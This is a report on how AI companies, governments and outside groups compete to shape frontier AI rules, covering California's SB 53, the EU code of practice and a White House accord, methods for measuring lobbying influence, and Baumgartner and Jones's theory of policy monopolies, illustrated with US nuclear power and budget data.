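# Who shapes the rules for frontier AI, and how influence moves among companies, governments and outside groups

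## The actors, the kinds of rules, and how influence is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Rules for these models come from US states, Congress, the White House, federal agencies, the European Union and the companies that build the models. Nearly all date from after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, companies, officials and outside groups (actors that are neither AI companies nor government, such as campaigners, unions and academics) have competed over what the rules require and who writes them. It is hard to work out who won each contest, because the group that lobbies hardest is often not the one that changed the result.

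### What counts as frontier AI, and why few companies build it

Most lawmakers define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, because "most capable" is too vague a test. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the libertarian Reason Foundation explained in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The threshold for the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act is ten times lower, at 10^25. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put three models above the Californian threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen between the two.

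Training computation is also a worse proxy for capability than lawmakers assumed. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so legislators set a threshold without knowing which models it would cover.

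Few companies can build frontier models because few can raise the money, buy the chips and hire the specialists. The supply chain behind these models is even more concentrated. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all of the most advanced machines for printing them. The cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the data centers that most developers rent.

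### The actors and what each brings

Developers have knowledge that nobody else has. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes a bargain based on that knowledge, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. This is a reasonable response to a shortage of evidence, but it also gives companies the first say over what good practice looks like.

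Among other businesses, chip and cloud firms control inputs that every developer needs. Investors supply money and expect a return. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, the largest offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Trade associations let many firms lobby under one name. Some also do technical work, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on how to test whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon.

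Companies in the AI industry disagree about which rules they want. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to block shipments of AI chips to China, InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), while Nvidia earns money by selling them. Anthropic also split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts Senate proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Smaller firms worry mainly that rules written for the largest companies will one day apply to them. Companies' positions also change. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, urged senators to regulate AI in May 2023, but two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The free-market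 R Street Institute traced this change in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025).

Legislatures can bind companies by law, and state legislatures have been the busiest. The Institute for Law & AI counted more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Governors and presidents sign or veto bills and issue orders, and agencies write the detailed rules. Government testing institutes are newer, and their skilled staff can examine a model before its public release. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical guidance several bills in Congress would have encouraged companies to follow. R Street points out that Congress has given NIST few regulatory powers, so CAISI's tests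 inform decisions that other officials make.

Outside groups have less money and no formal authority, and they rely on expertise, numbers and publicity. Advocacy groups concerned with catastrophic risk campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the later SB 53, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it. Among academics, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while researchers who favor openly published models joined smaller companies in opposing it, as Leicht (2024) recounts in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*. Independent evaluators test models or review the companies' own tests, but they depend on the companies for material. One of them, METR, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the Anthropic risk report it was assessing relies substantially on evidence the public cannot see.

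The press decides which of these disputes the public hears about. An Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 set off a national argument about slowing AI down, which the Associated Press covered in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*, carried by Boston 25 News. Voters choose the officials who decide on the rules, but rarely based on AI alone.

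People also move between companies, governments and outside groups. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had gone to Anthropic, another to a California state agency, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI.

### Five kinds of rule

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and an executive signs. The main American example is SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with civil penalties for those that do not. Only the legislature, a court or an overriding federal law can undo it.

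An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the government's own agencies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A president or governor can issue an order quickly, but a successor can repeal it just as quickly. Trump repealed President Biden's AI order as soon as he returned to office.

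An agency rule has the force of law but rests on powers that a legislature has already granted. The US export controls on advanced AI chips are agency rules. The government announced them in late 2022 and has rewritten them several times since, without a new vote in Congress.

A code of practice falls between a law and a voluntary commitment. The EU's AI Act puts four broadly worded duties on developers of the most powerful models. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which companies can choose to sign, spells out how to meet those duties, so much of the fighting was over its details. The final text calls for outside evaluation of models, but developers can skip this if their model resembles one already considered safe or if they cannot find adequate experts.

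A voluntary commitment binds a company only as far as the company chooses to keep it. Trump signed one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six companies on the same day as his order about terminology. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. In December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

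The weaker forms of rules often shape the stronger ones. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, while the most demanding proposals failed. Companies may have gotten the laws they wanted, or legislators may have seen existing practice as the only tested option. The pattern alone is not enough to tell which.

### Activity, access and influence

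Political scientists distinguish involvement, access and prominence from influence. Halpin and Fraussen (2017), in *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups*, use "involvement" for contact that a group can start on its own, such as sending a comment to an agency. "Access" is contact that an official must grant, such as an invitation to testify or a seat on a closed advisory committee. "Prominence" is the status of the few groups that officials automatically think of as the voice of a constituency. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, adopts a standard definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants from a decision and the decision itself.

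Altman's 2023 Senate testimony shows the difference between access and influence. The invitation to testify gave him a high level of access, and OpenAI was then openly advocating licenses for powerful models. When he returned in 2025, Congress had passed no licensing law, and he no longer wanted one.

Dür gives three reasons why influence is hard to measure. It runs through several channels: direct lobbying, public campaigns, elections, and officials' concern about where firms will invest. Groups also counteract each other, so one that seems to have gained nothing may have prevented a worse outcome. And influence can come early, when officials decide what to propose, or late, when they put a law into effect, so a researcher who looks only at the final vote will miss influence at both stages.

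### Three ways to measure influence, and how each goes wrong

The most common method, process tracing, follows a decision step by step to establish what a group wanted, what it did, whom it met, how officials responded and what changed. SB 53 offers unusually good material for this. In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups were "opposed unless amended", according to a staff analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). By September the bill no longer required independent audits from 2030 or let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, and its revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The committee wrote that the changes were made "to address opposition concerns".

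Officials seldom leave a record that plain, and it is good evidence that opponents narrowed the bill. But it does not show which opponents mattered, or rule out that the sponsor was trying to satisfy Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 the year before. Tracing can also miss influence, because lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the record, and a strict researcher may read a missing record as missing influence. Interviewees misremember, or have reasons to misstate what happened. A group can also have influence without lobbying much. Dür's example is EU farm policy, where the European Commission is likely to anticipate the farm lobby's reaction before proposing any reform.

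The second method, preference attainment, compares the outcome with what each group said it wanted. In its simplest form, the score is the distance |o − p| between the outcome o and the group's preferred point p, and a smaller distance counts as more success. Unlike tracing, this method works across hundreds of decisions. But *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) showed that results depend on whether the researcher includes the "reversion point" r, meaning what happens if there is no agreement. One natural way to include it is |r − p| − |o − p|, which measures how much closer the outcome is to the group's preferred point than no deal would have been.

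Suppose a developer wanted no California law at all. Compared with SB 1047, the passage of SB 53 looks like a success for that developer, since SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and other duties that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists among the main complaints about the earlier bill. But compared with no law, the developer lost. For SB 1047's supporters, SB 53 was less than they wanted but better than no law.

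The third method asks participants and observers who mattered. It is easy to use and can cover every channel of influence at once, but it records reputations for influence. Groups may exaggerate their influence to impress members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür notes that in studies of EU trade policy, non-governmental organizations complained about the power of business, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organizations. Outside experts may also repeat common beliefs about big companies. Charges of regulatory capture, meaning policy that harms the public interest because industry influenced the people who made it, call for the same caution. Leicht describes opponents applying the label to evaluation requirements simply because the requirements matched the safety agendas of leading developers.

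An invented case shows how a group can get credit for a rule it did not cause. An advocacy group asks a state senator to make AI companies report serious incidents within 72 hours. It campaigns for two months, and the final law sets a 72-hour deadline. The distance between the group's preference and the outcome is zero, the group claims victory in its newsletter, and lobbyists on both sides name the group when a researcher asks who mattered. But the senator's staff had copied the figure from the state's data-breach law a week before the group's first letter arrived. Only the date on the first draft shows this, so a researcher who began tracing with the letter would also miss it.

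Dür recommends using several methods together for this reason, and Halpin and Fraussen agree with other scholars that influence is best judged one issue at a time. Narrower claims are often safer. In October 2026, safety advocates criticized a leaked draft of a federal bill written by Anthropic, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). This is fair evidence that critics influenced a company's proposal, but it doesn't show whether they affected any law.

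### Main events, November 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Leicht |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety | CSIS |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act | CSIS |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California | Carnegie Endowment |
| January 2025 | President Trump repeals Biden's order | R Street Institute |
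| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | CSIS |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws | CSIS |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts the release of its Mythos model | CSIS |
| June 2026 | The White House sets up voluntary government testing before release | CSIS |
| September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher resigns with a public warning | Boston 25 News |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Infosecurity Magazine |
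| December 2026 | The six companies agree to hire outside auditors by December 31 | Stan |

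## How a small group controls an issue and how it loses control

Companies, campaigners and officials fought over SB 1047 and SB 53 in public, but most policy attracts far less attention. Governments face thousands of issues, and they cope by leaving each one to a policy subsystem, made up of the officials, firms, experts and groups that regularly deal with it. Sometimes a small group within the subsystem controls both how people understand the issue and which institution decides it. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this a policy monopoly. Their account of how monopolies form and collapse draws on older work about why the number of people in a dispute affects who wins.

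### Why the losing side wants a bigger fight

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that a dispute changes as soon as someone new joins it, whatever that person does, because newcomers almost always shift the balance between the two sides. The side that expects to win therefore has a reason to keep the dispute small, and the side that expects to lose has a reason to recruit bystanders. Appeals to privacy, free enterprise and local control help to keep a dispute small. Appeals to equality and justice bring in outsiders. Slow procedures do too, because delay gives campaigners time to find supporters.

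Moving a dispute to a higher level of government can greatly increase the number of people who might join in. In his 1960 book *The Semisovereign People*, Schattschneider gives the example of a village of 1,000 people in a state of 3.5 million. Taking the village's quarrel to the state multiplies that number by 3,500, according to Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of student notes on the book.

A losing side can bring in more people, but it can also change the subject of the dispute. *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of the same book (Schattschneider, 1960), describes how this rearranges the two sides. Suppose that 100 legislators are debating whether new rules would slow down an industry, and 60 of them side with the industry. Its opponents could try to change the minds of 11 of the 60, or they could turn the debate toward children's safety. If 25 of the industry's supporters care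 more about that, the opponents now have 65 votes, though nobody has changed their mind about whether the rules would slow the industry down. This is why Schattschneider called the power to define the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

He also argued that institutions favor some disputes over others. The surest way to stop a conflict from developing is to have no public body with authority to deal with it, and legislative procedure gives leaders many ways to keep awkward subjects off the floor. He thought lobbying groups don't correct this, because business and better-off people dominate them.

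Schattschneider offered all this as a way of looking at politics and said that nobody could prove it. He gave examples but no measure of how large a conflict was or when it grew. Widening a conflict is risky for those who do it, because the newcomers may have their own aims.

### Iron triangles and issue networks

Other scholars studied the small groups that make policy when nobody widens the conflict. Their best-known image is the iron triangle. *Iron Triangles*, an encyclopedia entry, defines it as an alliance of a regulated industry or other special interest, the legislative committees that oversee it, and the agency that regulates it. The committee protects the agency's budget, the agency writes rules that the industry can accept, and the industry gives the committee's members political support. The resulting regulation usually protects the industry. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration,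 for example, say that drug companies have had too much influence over its decisions, with help from Congress.

In 1978 the political scientist Hugh Heclo replied that this picture was "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete". He argued that scholars looking for the few people who held power overlooked the many whose expertise and contacts shaped how officials used it. He called these groups issue networks. They included academics, activists, funders and policy specialists, who joined because they knew and cared about a subject, not always because they had money at stake. Issue networks have no clear boundary, and often nobody is in charge.

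An open network can still exclude the public. Heclo worried that specialists would settle the terms of a debate before elected officials and voters took part in it. Sánchez Querubín describes this as Heclo's concern for democratic legitimacy. The same concern applies to frontier AI, where researchers and policy specialists often disagree but share technical knowledge that most legislators and voters lack.

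In a later review of their theory in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) treat "iron triangle" and "issue network" as labels that each describe a subsystem at one point in time. One interest may dominate a subsystem in one decade and face strong rivals in the next. This shifted the question from which label is right to what turns a closed group into an open one.

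### How control holds and how it breaks

Baumgartner and Jones explained how small groups control an issue and lose control of it in a 1991 article, *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, and a 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. In their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), they said they would show how powerful economic interests such as the nuclear, pesticide and tobacco industries can lose.

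A monopoly depends on a venue, meaning a body with authority to decide the issue, and on a definition of the issue that justifies leaving the decision there. Baumgartner and Jones call the prevailing definition the policy image. It mixes facts with emotional appeal and works best when it is simple and connects to widely held values such as progress. The venue and the definition support each other. If people see an industry as a matter for engineers, they will leave it to a committee of specialists. The committee then hears mostly from engineers and describes the issue in their terms in its reports.

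Challenges to this arrangement usually fade because of negative feedback, in which the response to a disturbance reduces it, as a thermostat reduces changes in temperature. A critic complains, the agency makes a small concession, and most people lose interest. Policy still changes, but in small steps that the insiders have negotiated. The insiders don't need to silence critics as long as people outside the subsystem don't care.

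Insiders start to lose control when a challenger draws attention to another side of the issue, even though the facts may be old. People and governments have limited attention, as the next section explains, and tend to judge a complicated issue by one aspect at a time, so a shift in focus from jobs to safety can reverse what they want without changing their values. Redefining the issue also gives other officials a reason to step in. For example, a health committee with no obvious role in electricity supply can get involved when the concern is radiation.

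The United States has many policy venues, so a challenger who fails in one can try another. Baumgartner and Jones, for example, trace most of the action that led to the national settlement with cigarette companies to the legal theories of Mississippi's attorney general, which others copied. Divided government normally protects existing policy because change needs the agreement of several bodies. But it also gives many officials some claim on a new issue, and those who get involved late mostly want change.

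At that point positive feedback can take over, where each change makes further change more likely. Press coverage prompts hearings, the hearings produce more coverage, and politicians join in because others have. Baumgartner and colleagues cite federal crime policy in the late 1960s. Press stories about crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three trends then separated, and the issue went back to its specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three was the main cause.

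Public interest fades, so its lasting effects depend on the institutions that people create or change while it is high. New agencies, legal rights and committee powers give the challengers a permanent place in the subsystem. The subsystem then settles into a different pattern of small changes.

Attention can also build a monopoly. According to Baumgartner and Jones, a wave of criticism tends to break up an arrangement, while in a wave of enthusiasm the public is excited about a new technology and officials set up institutions that favor its makers. Attention often fails to change policy, because opponents can still weaken a reform while it is being written. Some subsystems also survive open conflict. Baumgartner and colleagues cite research on federal land management, where people who disagreed strongly managed their disputes well enough to avoid a collapse. In other subsystems, opponents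 who deal with each other for years adjust their beliefs and compromise.

### Civilian nuclear power in the United States

Baumgartner and Jones's most fully developed case is nuclear power, which began with a wave of enthusiasm. Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the physicist Alvin Weinberg told a Senate committee that atomic power could "cure as well as kill", according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, today's federal nuclear safety agency. By 1955, Baumgartner and Jones write, Americans believed nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter".

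Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for developing nuclear weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history. A single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, did most of the oversight, and its members generally wanted the industry to grow. The same small group of officials, scientists and companies controlled the issue for about two decades after the Second World War.

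To find out when control weakened, Baumgartner and Jones counted the magazine articles on nuclear power listed in the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature* over time and sorted them into favorable and critical. They did much the same with congressional hearings, and they collected data on regulation and share prices. They also used figures on the underlying problem, which they called "reality checks", to test whether attention simply followed events. They plotted these trends and compared them without elaborate statistics.

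Critical press articles began to outnumber favorable ones in the late 1960s, before Congress turned critical and about a decade before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. This is good evidence against the common belief that the accident ended the nuclear industry's political protection. It is weaker evidence that the press caused the change, because journalists were partly reporting what critics were already doing.

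Between 1969 and 1971, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), those critics fought the agency over radiation, the heated water that plants released, and its licensing hearings. In the spring of 1971, one of them, Dan Ford, found a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. It gave public groups 30 days to request a hearing on Boston Edison's application to run its new Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. No newspaper had reported it. Ford wrote to the Boston papers asking them to tell their readers, but the only result was a brief article in the *Boston Globe*, and hardly anyone knew that the public had a legal right to take part. Ford set out to make sure that a hearing took place.

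In 1971 the AEC proposed stricter standards, and a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the agency had to make its own assessment of environmental harm when it licensed a plant. The critics could now use the courts and the licensing process as well as the press.

Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, examined a sample of plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation had a major effect on both licensing and costs. She traced this to the regulators' inability to settle how much risk society should accept. Engineers could answer technical questions but had no special authority on how much danger was tolerable, so opponents could keep raising that issue in licensing hearings for one plant after another.

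Congress then abolished the AEC in a 1974 law and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which, unlike the AEC, did not have to promote the industry. The AEC had held the main responsibility for nuclear safety until 1975 (Walker 1997). The Joint Committee lost its powers in 1977.

Public opinion moved more slowly than the press. In 1971, 58 percent of Americans said they would accept a nuclear plant in their community, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Many insiders never changed their minds. An article in the Cato Institute's archive reports that by 1983 hearings had become more numerous and more critical, yet most of the decision makers in its survey still supported nuclear power. Those surveyed included people from trade associations, insurers and government agencies, and some had a stake in the industry. Even so, the result fits Schattschneider's argument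 that a group can lose control of an issue while its own members remain convinced.

The new issue definition was not necessarily fairer than the old one. The Los Angeles Times also described a 13-year study of seven major news outlets, which found that coverage of nuclear power was unfair and stressed the alleged dangers. Baumgartner and Jones's theory concerns which side of the issue people paid attention to, so it doesn't depend on who was right about reactor safety.

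The case is less conclusive about why American utilities stopped building reactors. In the 1970s construction costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed, which would have hurt the industry under any regulator. Cohen found that public participation also raised costs, so the economic and political explanations overlap. The French case makes the political explanation more plausible. France's central government and a single state-owned utility made the main decisions, and opponents had few other venues. By 2000 nuclear plants supplied more than three-quarters of French electricity, compared with about a fifth in the United States. But France also had little coal or oil of its own, so the difference in venues can't account for the whole gap.

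### When few people are watching

Baumgartner and Jones explain how attention can break up a group's control. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines what business gains when attention stays low, using the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules decide who controls large companies, but few voters follow them. Culpepper found that managers usually got the rules they wanted.

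He argued that managers have several advantages. They understand the subject better than legislators and reporters, who therefore tend to defer to them. Their companies can afford to lobby on a technical matter for years, and officials often hand the drafting of rules to informal working groups in which managers are well represented. These advantages shrink once voters start to care, because politicians then have more to gain by siding with the public. This often happens with executive pay.

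Schattschneider saw part of this in 1957, when he wrote that the political consequences of a policy depend heavily on its visibility. His example was taxation, which governments find easier when people barely notice they are paying. Culpepper added a comparison across countries and an explanation of why expertise matters more in private. His argument doesn't require a policy monopoly, because business can win a quiet decision in a subsystem it doesn't usually dominate, so long as voters ignore that decision.

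A developer that loses a public vote on a bill may still do well when officials write the technical standards, because fewer people follow that stage and the developer knows more than the officials do. A fair test of a company's influence would compare its results on well-known and obscure decisions.

Culpepper's argument has limits. The early history of nuclear power shows that business can also do very well when many people are paying attention, if they approve of what they see. And when companies disagree, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did over the Massachusetts evaluation proposal, low attention may help business in general, but we can't predict from it which company will win.

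### Spotting a monopoly before it falls

The most serious objection to the theory is that it identifies monopolies only in hindsight. If an arrangement collapses, a researcher can say that it was a monopoly and that a new issue definition broke it. If it survives, the researcher can say that negative feedback was still at work. Because the theory fits either outcome, it can't explain why one happened rather than the other. The choice of cases adds to the problem, since the book's main examples included nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, whose reputations had already collapsed.

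The definition itself partly answers this objection. While a monopoly still exists, a researcher can check whether one committee holds most of the hearings on an issue and whether most coverage is favorable. By Baumgartner and Jones's data, nuclear power would have met both criteria in 1960. These measures would show that a monopoly existed, but not when it would end.

The 1993 book covered nine issues, according to *Studying Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, 2000). Baumgartner and Jones went on to build the Policy Agendas Project, a much larger set of records on what American government has paid attention to since the Second World War. With data on all subjects, the two researchers no longer had to start from industries that had already lost control of their issues. Other researchers have since reported the same pattern of long stability and sudden change in areas such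 as drug review, gun control and hospital rates, though this summary comes from a review by the researchers who developed the theory.

Baumgartner and colleagues largely concede the point about timing. In their work on government budgets, they write that tracing every cause behind each change is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Instead, they predict the overall pattern of changes, with a great many tiny ones, few moderate ones and more very large ones than chance would produce. They also say that if sudden changes appeared at only some levels of the budget, or only in some periods, they would have to question whether the theory applied. The theory can therefore be tested across hundreds of policies, but it can't predict when a particular monopoly will fall.

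## Limited attention: why policy stands still and then jumps

Baumgartner and Jones found that policy on subjects as different as nuclear power and crime stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly. They attribute this pattern to a limit that all governments share, which political scientists call limited or bounded attention. People and institutions can deal with only a few issues at once. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) develops this idea into a general account of how governments process information, from noticing a problem to choosing a response. It distinguishes how serious a problem is from when officials act on it, and companies and campaigners who want to shape AI rules have to consider both.

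### Leaders take issues in turn, committees work side by side

A president or the leaders of a legislature can push only a few issues at a time, and they leave most of the rest to policy subsystems, where committees and agencies work on hundreds of subjects at once. Oregon State University's *Week 4*, a page of course notes, explains that scholars describe this division of labor in terms borrowed from computing, with leaders processing issues in series and subsystems processing them in parallel.

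Parallel processing lets a government handle many issues at once, but it can also insulate a subsystem from the rest of politics. The course notes give an example from a 2012 study of American farm policy by Worsham and Stores. Civil rights had become a major national issue by 1960, but the House did not discuss Black farmers until 1997, and the Senate did not until 2000. The agriculture committees handled most farm bills and hearings, and nobody in either chamber wanted to raise civil rights there. In 1999 the Department of Agriculture agreed to pay restitution for discrimination in loan programs that went back to the 1930s.

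An issue usually leaves its subsystem when signs of trouble pass a threshold. According to *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009), officials may not even track the problem until then, but afterwards they rush to make up for past neglect and may set up an agency to do so. The agency tends to carry on after the problem has eased, because officials have made long-term commitments and settled into routines.

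The threshold also moves, falling when leaders are already dealing with a related issue and rising during a war or an economic crisis. An AI incident that would prompt hearings in a quiet month may get no response in a busy one. A change of government can lower the threshold if the new party cares about a problem that the old one ignored, but large shifts in priorities often come at other times. Baumgartner and colleagues cite research on the speeches in which British governments set out their plans for the year, which found that only six of the 27 largest shifts came in a new government's first year.

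### Friction

*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) uses "friction" to mean the difficulty that institutions add to turning a signal into a decision. Officials have to notice a problem, gather information about it and then reach agreement. In the United States, agreement is the hardest part because a federal law normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president. Friction increases as a proposal advances. Holding a hearing is easier than scheduling a vote, and passing a bill in one house is easier than passing it in both. OpenAI's licensing idea, for example, was discussed at a Senate hearing but did not become law.

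Jones and colleagues' main example is Social Security, the American public pension. After Congress amended the program in 1939, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged expansion, advisory commissions recommended it, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Congress made only two very minor adjustments in eleven years. Then in August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 percent and covered far more people. Real spending grew 3 percent in the year before the law, 25 percent in the next year and 37 percent in the year after that.

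An invented example shows how friction changes the timing of policy but not its amount. Suppose a legislature receives signals about a problem over eight sessions, and each signal's size is the amount of new action it would justify. The legislature acts only when the action justified but not yet taken totals at least 5, and then it takes all of it at once.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
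|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New signal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Unmet total | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Action taken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Without friction, the bottom row would match the top one. Both rows add up to 14, an average of 1.75 per session, but friction raises the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) from 1.44 to 9.44. Policy is smoother with less friction. If the legislature acted at 3 instead of 5, its actions would be 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 0, 4 and 4, with a variance of 3.19.

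In session 8 the signal was 4 but the response was 8, because half of the response came from signals in sessions 5 to 7. Opponents could still call it an overreaction, and a campaign group that started work that session could claim credit for all 8. The first section described a similar problem of false credit, but here the group may have helped to push the total over the threshold, even though it did not create the backlog. With real backlogs, nobody keeps a running total, so officials in a hurry may do more or less than the problem calls for.

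### Measuring how far policy jumps

Researchers can't record every signal that reaches a government, so they can't fill in the top row of the table for a real legislature. Instead, they count policy changes and compare them with the pattern they would expect if governments responded in proportion to their problems. That pattern is a normal distribution, or bell curve, which tends to appear when many independent influences are added together. A national government faces thousands of problems, some getting worse while others improve. Friction should produce more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve, and fewer moderate ones.

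The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis:

k = E[(X − μ)⁴] / (E[(X − μ)²])²

Here X is a change, μ is the mean change and E means "the average of". The fourth power gives much more weight to changes far from the mean, and dividing by the square of the variance removes the effect of ordinary spread. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A higher value means heavier tails, so extreme changes are more common than in a normal distribution. In the invented case the variance rises more than sixfold, but kurtosis goes only from 2.3 to 2.7, because eight numbers are too few to show rare extremes. Researchers need hundreds of changes to find heavy tails.

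Kaplaner and Steinebach identify two weaknesses of kurtosis in *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*. Kurtosis describes the tails of a distribution, because values near the mean hardly affect it, but scholars often read it as a measure of how tall the central peak is. A few outliers can also dominate it. When Kaplaner and Steinebach removed the three most extreme values from a simulated sample of 10,000, kurtosis fell sharply.

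Many researchers therefore use L-kurtosis, which works with small sorted samples instead of fourth powers:

τ₄ = λ₄ / λ₂

λ₂ = ½ E(X₂:₂ − X₁:₂)

λ₄ = ¼ E(X₄:₄ − 3X₃:₄ + 3X₂:₄ − X₁:₄)

X₃:₄ is the third smallest of four values drawn at random. λ₂ measures spread and is half the average gap between two random draws. λ₄ is based on the gap between the largest and smallest of four draws, minus three times the gap between the middle two. It is large when a few values lie far from a tight cluster. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.123.

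### American institutions, 2003

Jones and colleagues gathered 15 data sets with 305,486 observations. For news stories, hearings, laws and executive orders, they used records in which each item is classified under one of 19 subjects, and measured how much each subject's share changed from year to year. If health went from 10 percent of hearings to 12 percent, they counted a change of 20 percent. They pooled the changes for all subjects and years. For comparison, they added election swings, a century of daily movements in the Dow Jones stock index, and federal budgets.

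They ranked the institutions in advance by how hard it is to reach a decision in each, from stock markets and elections, through news coverage and hearings, to laws and then budgets. Every data set had a kurtosis above 3. The average was 6.37 for elections, markets and news, 22.84 for hearings, executive orders, laws and specialist coverage of Congress, and 72.42 for budgets. This is the main evidence that later stages, where decisions are harder to reach, produce more extreme changes.

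The order within these groups was less tidy. Laws had a kurtosis of 23.81, below the 29.28 for House hearings, although passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing. Executive orders scored only 9.75. When the researchers estimated the shape of the tails directly instead of using kurtosis, laws ranked highest of the three, followed by executive orders and then hearings. That is closer to the ranking, but because it depends on the choice of measure, it deserves less confidence than the gap between budgets and everything else.

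Increases also came in bigger jumps than cuts. Jones and colleagues fitted the budget data for 1947 to 2000 to a power law, in which the number of changes above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. By their estimates, doubling the size threshold left a little over half as many increases but only about a third as many cuts. Governments move into new areas faster than they leave old ones. If that holds for AI, whoever drafts the first major law has an advantage, because later legislators will find it hard to repeal.

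### Three countries and many budgets, 2009

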